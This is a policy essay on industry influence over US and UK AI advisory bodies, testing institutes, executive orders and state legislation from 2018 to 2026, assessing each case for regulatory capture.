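Between 2018 and 2024, Congress and two administrations set up several bodies to advise them on AI, and executives of the largest technology companies sat on most of them. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the 1972 law on outside advisers, largely determined whether the public could observe their work. Courts had already settled the law's scope in disputes over health care and energy.

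### When outsiders can advise in private

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), codified in the United States Code as *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), applies to any committee, task force or similar group that a president or agency sets up or uses to get advice. It requires the group to file a charter, announce its meetings, hold them in public, keep detailed minutes and let people read its drafts and working papers. The group can close part of a meeting only if the president or the head of the agency gives written reasons.

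The law also requires the membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", but does not define balance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an agency that chooses to create a committee must submit a plan showing that it will consider people who are affected by the subject, interested in it or qualified to discuss it. FACA does not limit how many seats an industry may hold.

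The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to a group made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. One outside member ends the exemption, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains, so lawsuits have depended on who counts as a member.

In 1993, Hillary Clinton chaired President Clinton's health care task force, whose other members were cabinet secretaries and senior White House officials. It held one public hearing and then met at least 20 times behind closed doors. Groups representing doctors and health care consumers sued, arguing that the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applied because the president's wife was a private citizen. A federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Silberman (1993) wrote that Congress had treated a president's spouse much like a White House aide by providing staff to help with official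 work. He added that applying FACA to the task force would raise a serious constitutional question, because presidents need confidential advice.

The same ruling gave the plaintiffs another argument, based on the working group under Ira Magaziner that supplied the task force's options. The group had about 300 permanent federal employees, 40 temporary ones and an unknown number of consultants from medicine, universities and business. Silberman held that a consultant who regularly attended and participated fully could count as a member, even without any authority to make decisions. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to determine whether any consultants had done so. The administration released the working group's records in 1994, before that court had decided.

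The litigation over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force made it much harder to obtain a presidential committee's records by arguing that outsiders had in effect become members. President George W. Bush created the task force in January 2001 and appointed only federal officials. The Sierra Club and Judicial Watch sued for its records, alleging that energy executives and lobbyists had in effect become members while environmental groups were shut out, according to The New York Sun's *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Against Cheney*. Judge Randolph (2005), in *In Re Cheney*, held for a unanimous appeals court that an outsider belongs to a presidential committee only if he has a vote or, where the committee decides by consensus, a veto. He accepted that an outsider without either might still change the members' minds. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group that had supported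 the plaintiffs in the Supreme Court, said the decision effectively ended their effort to learn who had taken part.

The vote-or-veto test is easy to apply, and it lets officials speak frankly to each other. But information capture does not require a vote, because a company that supplies officials' only forecast can shape their advice without attending the meeting where they adopt it. A president can therefore keep an industry's influence out of view by appointing only officials, as Trump did for the Super Intelligence Force, and letting them consult companies separately. Requiring officials to publish a list of those consultations would reveal much of what the Sierra Club wanted to know while keeping the officials' own discussions private.

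### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend how the US should develop AI for defense and security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led its 15 members. According to a list kept by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), four others worked for companies that sell cloud computing to the government: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. The rest included university and laboratory researchers, investors and former officials. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) called the commissioners a diverse group in their *Joint Written Testimony* to Congress. The members did come from different professions, but none came from a labor union or a consumer group.

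During its first year the commission received more than 100 briefings and held dozens of meetings, none open to the public. EPIC asked for access and for records, and sued in September 2019 when it got neither. In December a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, and that in any case the commissioners were federal employees.

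McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected both arguments in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Congress had made the commissioners federal employees, but only temporary ones, and FACA's exemption covers only full-time or permanent part-time staff. He also pointed out that the law creating the AI commission exempted a different commission, on cybersecurity. He reasoned that Congress would have done the same for the AI commission if it had wanted it to meet in private.

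EPIC reported that the rulings forced the commission to hold public meetings and give EPIC thousands of pages of documents. These included commissioners' emails, materials from the closed meetings, and an exchange about a footnote criticizing the GDPR, from which the commission had removed the correspondents' names. Investigations of capture need this kind of evidence, but the FACA ruling came more than a year after the commissioners first met, when they had already chosen their topics and published an interim report. The ruling also did not change who served on the commission.

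### Who stood to gain from the commission's advice

In its final report, in March 2021, the commission mostly asked the government to spend more and to use more AI. According to Fortune (2023), it proposed a "modest down payment" of $40 billion. It wanted federal spending on AI research outside defense to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Wired reported that the commission wanted the Pentagon to build a platform for AI projects on services from "vetted cloud companies" and to automate office work with commercial AI. By the commission's own count, Congress had already put 19 of its recommendations into the defense law of December 2020.

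Simonite's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) pointed out that companies represented on the commission could expect to profit from this, since they competed for Pentagon contracts. In December 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Employees of all four had served as commissioners. The companies would probably have won the work without the commission's help, because they were the country's largest cloud suppliers and the Pentagon had begun planning a single giant cloud contract before the commission existed.

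A proposal for a national AI research infrastructure is harder to judge. The commission presented it as a way to "democratize" research by giving university scientists access to computing power. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) repeats researcher Meredith Whittaker's objection that public money would go to research that suits the industry. A pilot program began in January 2024, using computing power from federal laboratories and companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. It benefited scientists who could not have afforded this equipment, as well as suppliers who wanted scientists to become used to their products. Government-owned computers would have helped the scientists while giving suppliers less of this benefit, but would have cost taxpayers more.

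Schmidt's investments drew the sharpest complaints. A CNBC investigation reprinted by Newsio (2022) reported that he made several direct investments in AI startups while he led the commission. Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist at a watchdog group, called this "absolutely a conflict of interest". CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any law or ethics rule, and he had filed a 38-page financial disclosure. Air & Space Forces Magazine said he led the investors in Rebellion Defense, a startup that sells AI to the military. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* reports that in 2019 his foundation put $17 million into an investment with links to China, whose AI he was warning about.

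The commission does not meet the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Congress had asked how to advance AI for national security, so advice to buy more of it was within the commission's task. Anyone who thinks the public interest called for restraint is objecting to the mandate Congress wrote. EPIC made the narrower criticism that the commission proposed no limits for Congress to enact itself, though EPIC had asked for some. The commission did recommend risk assessments, an independent auditor for government AI and a task force to propose legal limits. EPIC also noted that the report did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. The commission's composition may explain these omissions, although a panel of retired generals might well have left out the same things.

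In May 2023 Schmidt argued that the leading companies should agree on AI safeguards among themselves, because "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible." If he was right, the government would always depend on the industry for its facts. His commission had a better answer, which was to train technical staff for the government at a digital service academy. VentureBeat lists the academy among the commission's recommendations, but Congress has not created it.

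The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. It employed many of the commission's former staff, according to Federal News Network's *Tech panel pushes ‘new public-private model’ for competition with China*. Fortune (2025) reported that Schmidt was still its chairman and main funder. EPIC's lawsuit had opened the commission's meetings to the public, but the successor is private and can choose what to publish.

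### Sam Altman's proposal for a licensing agency

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made AI a subject for the whole of Congress. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the US should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that violated safety standards. He also wanted independent experts to audit models, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers.

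Critics replied that licences would protect OpenAI, which already had a leading model, lawyers and access to senators, while every new competitor would need the government's permission to catch up. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who testified beside Altman, supported an agency but warned that heavy requirements could keep out small companies while achieving little else. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had an interest too, because it gave away its models for others to modify and a licensing agency might have stopped this.

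Altman asked Congress not to hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. This weakens the charge, as a revenue threshold does, because at first only OpenAI and a few rivals would have needed a licence. But such a threshold would begin to apply to a startup just as it became a serious competitor. How much licensing protected OpenAI would have depended on details that Altman left open, such as how long a review would take and whether models already on sale would need one.

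OpenAI's conduct elsewhere is hard to explain as simply sincere or simply an attempt at capture. Documents published by Time magazine in June 2023 showed that the company had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose models like its own as "high risk" under the AI Act. It was resisting rules on its current products while asking for strict rules on future models elsewhere. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous". This is some evidence that he had not wanted licences as a barrier to entry, since OpenAI had more customers to protect by then than in 2023. But he may also have adapted to an administration that disliked regulation.

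Other large companies disagreed about licensing. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, supported it. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified at the same hearing as Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a plan for a licensing body, but the Senate never voted on it. OpenAI's proposal therefore did not change policy, so it did not result in regulatory capture.

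Leach looked for a subtler kind of influence in the six hearings on AI that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because their success protects American values. If the senators took these ideas from the witnesses, that would be close to cultural capture.

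The study does not establish that they did. It counts ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, but its list names 21 witnesses, eight of them serving technology executives. Leach labels two more, Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as partly industry, but both wanted stricter regulation. Leach also quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so the senator cannot have picked it up from him.

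### The closed Senate forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings would educate senators too slowly. With Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he organized nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. FACA did not apply because it covers advice to presidents and agencies, not Congress. Senate committee hearings are normally public, but the forums were not committee hearings, and Schumer closed them to reporters and the public.

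The first forum brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Schmidt and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. Schumer also invited critics and people who might lose from AI, including the civil rights lawyer Maya Wiley, the AI researcher Deborah Raji and Liz Shuler, president of the country's largest federation of unions. The later forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and catastrophic risks. In all, more than 150 people took part.

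Senators from both parties objected to the format. Elizabeth Warren complained that technology billionaires could address senators without facing tough questions in public. Hawley said he did not understand why the Senate would invite the biggest monopolists to advise it and then shut the public out. Schumer's defenders thought people would speak more openly without cameras, as Silberman had written of presidents' advisers. Many participants published written statements, so their opening positions were public, but outsiders could not see which arguments persuaded the senators or what a chief executive said when Shuler or Raji contradicted him.

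In May 2024 the four organizers published a 31-page roadmap. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense, the figure Schmidt's commission had proposed three years earlier. On most other subjects, the senators asked committees to consider legislation. They supported a federal privacy law and wanted a method for deciding when the government should require tests before a model's release. They did not propose Altman's licensing agency.

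Civil-society groups, including the AI Now Institute, answered with a "shadow report" in which they called for binding rules and accused the roadmap of favoring industry. Stigler would have expected roughly this combination of generous funding and vague duties from a process in which companies had so much of the senators' attention. But four senators from two parties could also easily agree on it, since spending rarely divides them as much as regulation does. Congress has not approved research spending on that scale, so the industry did not get much from the roadmap either. The stronger criticism is that the forums took up most of the autumn of 2023, when public interest in AI legislation was high, and ended without a bill.

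### The Homeland Security board

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, pipelines and airports. The order used a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt advisory committees from FACA. A board with many company executives could therefore meet privately, even though it would have failed the test in the Cheney case.

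Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced 22 members in April 2024.

| Type of member | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Other companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Civil rights and technology nonprofits | 4 | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Center for Democracy and Technology |
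| Public officials | 3 | Governor of Maryland, mayor of Seattle |
| Universities and think tanks | 2 | Stanford, Brookings Institution |

Companies held 13 of the board's 22 seats. Some of this made sense, since airlines and energy companies run the infrastructure the board was supposed to protect. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, compared letting AI companies write their own rules to putting an ax murderer in charge of the murder laws. By the time TechTarget published *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*, the board had 23 members, and Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, noted that none came from a smaller AI company. Meta, the leading American developer of freely available models, was also missing, because Mayorkas had decided to leave out social media companies.

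Litan also called another part of Biden's order anticompetitive. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report the results of their safety tests, and Litan argued that only large companies could afford to comply. The numbers mostly contradict this. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A leading chip of the time could do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so such a model needed:

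10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million hours on one chip

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million, far more than most startups can afford. The order also required developers to report the tests they ran but did not prescribe an expensive set. Litan's objection is stronger for models trained mainly on biological data, because their threshold was a thousand times lower and a small company could cross it for about $140,000.

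The board helped write a framework that the department published in November 2024. It set out voluntary duties for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. Developers, for example, should test models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of the riskiest ones. Because these duties were voluntary, they created no barrier for small companies. The department had no general power over AI developers, so even a board made up entirely of their critics could not have produced binding rules. The lack of penalties is therefore not in itself evidence of corrosive capture, although ten technology executives helped produce the framework.

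President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. At the same time, his administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, ending the board after nine months.

Biden's White House set up a task force on data centers in September 2024, after a meeting with AI and energy companies. Its job was to coordinate agencies' policies and work with what the White House called "AI infrastructure leaders". According to TechTarget, the groups that objected included the Athena Coalition, which campaigns for small businesses against big technology companies. Emily Peterson-Cassin of Demand Progress, an advocacy group, pointed out that several companies at the meeting were under federal investigation for anticompetitive practices. The White House needed to consult the people who build data centers, but it could also have invited smaller cloud companies and people who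 live near the sites. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. Six months later Trump replaced that order with one meant to speed up permits.

### The House task force of 2024

In February 2024, House leaders of both parties appointed a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence with 12 Republicans, 12 Democrats and no company representatives. The chairman, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had a master's degree in AI and had founded a video game company. His Democratic counterpart, Ted Lieu, had studied computer science. Members with this background are better able to question companies' claims, although Obernolte's career could also have made him sympathetic to the industry. The task force consulted more than 100 experts at hearings and roundtables. Like the Senate forums, it was not subject to FACA.

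Its report of December 2024 runs to about 250 pages and makes 89 recommendations. The members were more worried about overregulation than about too little regulation. They thought that Congress should:

- let existing agencies handle AI in their own fields, so that the FDA, for example, would oversee it in medicine;
- legislate in steps, because nobody could write a lasting law for a technology that was changing so fast;
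- make compliance easier for small businesses;
- avoid restricting open models without better evidence that they cause harm.

The last two recommendations went against what critics thought the largest developers wanted. Relying on existing agencies also avoids creating a single AI regulator for companies to capture, but it gives them several agencies to influence, some with very few AI specialists. The members recognized this weakness and urged agencies to build their expertise. They did not set a threshold for exempting small companies, although that question matters most for competition.

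The task force was cautious about having federal law preempt state AI laws. Companies complained about having to follow different laws in different states, but the members stressed that preemption would raise difficult legal questions. Congress could override all state rules on a subject, or set a federal minimum and let states go further. The task force recommended first studying which rules already applied to AI in each industry. Five months later, without waiting for such a study, the House voted to suspend most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

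By late 2026 Congress had acted most clearly on fake sexual images. The task force had recommended giving victims of harmful AI-generated content the tools to respond, and the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 websites have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, which fits the task force's preference for using existing agencies. Meta, Google and other large companies supported the law, and few members of Congress wanted to defend people who post such images. Trump also followed the task force's advice on teaching AI in schools, with an executive order in April 2025. Congress had still passed no general law on AI, so the advice on phasing in rules and sparing small companies had little to apply to.

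## The UK taskforce that became a testing institute, and its US counterpart

The American advisory bodies of 2018 to 2024 learned much of what they knew about AI models from the companies that built them. In 2023 the British government tried to reduce this dependence by hiring researchers to test models itself. The United States soon set up a similar office with much less money. In 2026 the White House took closer control of that office while improvising a way to review new models before release.

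### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, the UK government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modeled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought the country's Covid-19 vaccines. Its chair reported directly to the prime minister and technology secretary, and had delegated authority to make decisions quickly. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By then it was a lasting part of the technology department, and its main work was testing models.

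The chair, Ian Hogarth, had co-founded the concert service Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* reported that he had invested in more than 40 startups. He had money in the AI industry, but he had also argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race towards "God-like" AI.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four holdings that fell within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, sold the first three, along with a stake in another AI company, Faculty, and gave up any personal gain from Stability AI. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he took office, so he could not profit from any later rise. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies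 in which he had a stake, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside interests.

These terms were much stricter than any known to have applied to Eric Schmidt, who invested in AI startups while leading the US National Security Commission on AI, but they left some gaps. Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, although he stepped back from its decisions about companies the institute might test. The original announcement promised that he would sell holdings but did not name the companies. The department first published the register in October 2024, 16 months after his appointment, according to the register's update history. Until then, outsiders could not check whether the safeguards covered the right companies.

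### Whether in-house testers prevent information capture

The case for in-house staff is that they protect against information capture. If a company reports that its new model can't help an amateur break into a bank's computers, officials with their own testers can try the attack instead of just deciding whether to believe the company. *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a 2023 forum post, quotes Hogarth's appeal for specialists who wanted to "build out state capacity in AI safety".

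There is some evidence that this works. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models all list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by its US counterpart. The companies had tested these models extensively themselves, so the institute was adding information they did not have.

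But the institute can test only what companies let it test. In 2023 the leading developers promised early access to their models, but no law required them to give it. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to access before release. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it early access to several models later that year. Unlike a drug company dealing with the FDA, an AI company that disliked the institute's findings could offer less time or a less complete version of its next model, which gives testers a reason to be tactful in public.

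The institute also needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most such people have worked for the companies that make those models. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, came from OpenAI. Some staff will want to go back to the industry, where they can earn far more. Kwak's work on cultural capture suggests that staff may also trust former colleagues too readily. But some researchers leave AI companies because the risks worry them, and they know which claims to doubt. A long ban on returning to industry would reduce the conflict of interest but also discourage applicants from an already small group.

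The institute has no power to block a release. It can warn the developer and inform ministers and other agencies, and Transformer credits it with real influence inside the British government. Companies have less reason to capture the institute because they can't use it to keep a rival's model off the market. They can still benefit if the public takes its involvement as a sign that a model is safe.

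In-house testers also can't correct the government's choice of which dangers to study if that choice is skewed. The taskforce helped prepare the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 unions, charities and academics said in an open letter that the summit marginalized the workers and communities AI affected most. They thought it concentrated on remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. The organizers had invited some critics, including the AI Now Institute, but company chief executives had far more prominent roles. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, one of the subjects those groups cared about most. The government said it wanted to concentrate on crime and national security, and no evidence has emerged that companies asked for the change.

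### The American center

The Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, established the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main work largely unchanged. It still tested models under voluntary agreements and served as the industry's main contact in government. But it also became partly an advocate for the companies it tested, because its new duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

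Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, writes that the narrowing began before Trump's return. At the institute's first workshop, in 2023, she asked that every working group address civil society's concerns, such as discrimination. Instead, the one group devoted to society became a group on safety and security.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute gets. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings the total to $15 million, and puts the UK figure at almost six times that. These comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year on its institute, though it has far fewer leading AI companies. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff.

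The center also lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

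That autumn the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on October 12 that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press cited two former officials as saying that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

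### Industry capture or political control

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Events earlier in 2026 look more like political control, in which elected leaders and their aides direct an agency's technical work for their own reasons. Burns lost his job partly because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. Security officials halted publication, while OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve the center's powers. OpenAI had its own reasons, since security agencies might have delayed its models for longer than the civilian testers it already knew. Companies with poor test results did benefit from the halt, but that doesn't show they asked for it.

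Political control can make capture easier, however. If one White House aide can overrule the technical staff, a company that wants to soften a finding only needs to persuade the aide. A published assessment would at least reveal the change, but the center has stopped publishing. The White House also has a reasonable argument for closer ties. Transformer reports that the center had little influence over the government's most important decisions about AI models in June, and technical staff can't prevent information capture if decision-makers ignore them. Moving three officials might get decision-makers to listen to the staff, but the administration could have moved them without stopping publication.

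A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's duties into law and authorize $20 million a year. This would make it harder for a president to abolish the center or change its purpose, but the center would still depend on companies for access to models.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first. The White House drafted an executive order in response. Trump was due to sign a broad version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order became narrower after the calls, which is better evidence of industry influence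 than anything that happened to CAISI. However, Trump said only that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft, so it is unclear how much the calls mattered.

Trump signed the narrower order on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out in three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
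2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can together choose the partners that get early access, to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order also states that nothing in this framework authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that developers would have few ways to contest a designation, because the evidence is classified and the order defines no standard. They would see their own results only "as appropriate".

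### Export controls on Anthropic

By then Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards against misuse. Another US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees in the United States. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported, so it switched off both models for everyone.

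Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. If so, the government had removed one company's product for an ability a rival's product also had. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders could not check it.

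The legal basis was also weak in places. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Three times between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. But the law firm Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for the concern that foreign military intelligence services might use such capable models.

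The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos on June 26 and withdrew all the controls on June 30. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to Transformer, the controls resulted from a struggle for influence among White House aides, cabinet members, Sacks and business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier.

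### The request to OpenAI

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the release on June 26 with about 20 partners, and that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said it did not want the process to become the "long-term default".

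CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In an interview covered by Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company had received approval, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

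The government finished the voluntary framework on time in August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had not yet seen the details. Companies outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join the program without being able to read its terms. By October the Commerce Department had used the reviews for top models from all three companies, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

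### Whether informal pressure is worse than a rule

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the US had moved within weeks from very loose control to control that was stricter and less predictable than written regulation. The FDA can reject a drug only for reasons listed in law. It must explain them in writing, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. An executive order called review voluntary, and public statements from officials and their allies seemed to welcome broad releases, but Anthropic still lost its product. Ball also faults Anthropic for releasing Fable without first making sure that the government would accept it. According to SmarterX, Ball was about to join OpenAI when he made a similar case in a later essay, so he had a stake in the matter, but he had criticized the arrangement before it affected GPT-5.6.

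*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches much the same conclusion. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could secretly hold back a model while approving one from a company his family had invested in. There is no evidence that this has happened. *After fierce debate, Trump opts for federal controls in AI development* (2026), from the right-leaning outlet The Blaze, raises the same worry about a future Democratic president.

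The government responds that companies decide when to release their models and that testing is voluntary. OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and OpenAI could not know what would happen if it refused. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, made a stronger argument in an interview with Curi, saying that fixed rules would assume "a static set of knowledge" and have unintended consequences. Some secrecy also makes sense, since publishing the tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass.

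The claim that informal control is more burdensome than a formal rule is only partly convincing. Fable was unavailable for about 18 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13, both less than the 30 days the framework allows for review. But developers can plan around a known 30-day wait far more easily than around a sudden recall.

The claim that the arrangement is less fair is more persuasive. OpenAI could station experts in Washington and negotiate with cabinet secretaries, but a small company could not. The arrangement can therefore act as a barrier to entry, even though OpenAI objected to it. Courts can't easily help, because a request leaves no formal order for a judge to review.

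Officials do not need so much discretion to address Kupor's concern about outdated rules. Congress could let them change the technical tests but fix the procedure in law, with a temporary power to stop a release, written reasons and a quick appeal. On the day it lost access to its models, Anthropic asked for a transparent process set by statute, and both Ball and the Center for American Progress want Congress to write one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking one candidate bill, the FRONTIER Act, after Democrats won both chambers in November 2026.

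## State AI working groups and the federal task force against state AI laws

Congress had passed no general AI law by December 2026, so states wrote their own. California asked a group of experts and interested parties for advice after its governor vetoed a bill, and Colorado did the same after its governor reluctantly signed one. The Trump administration considered many state laws overregulation, and in January 2026 it set up a task force of government lawyers to challenge them in court.

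### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to stop AI models from contributing to disasters such as large cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that required at least $100 million and 10²⁶ calculations, and modified versions on which another company had spent $10 million or more. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

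The State Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it, while the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi thought it would harm innovation. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) reported that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it.

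Critics said the bill would hurt startups. Few startups could spend $100 million on one model, but many build products on models that larger companies give away. If fear of liability had led Meta to stop giving its models away, those startups would have lost a supply of free models, even though the $100 million threshold exempted them from the bill's requirements.

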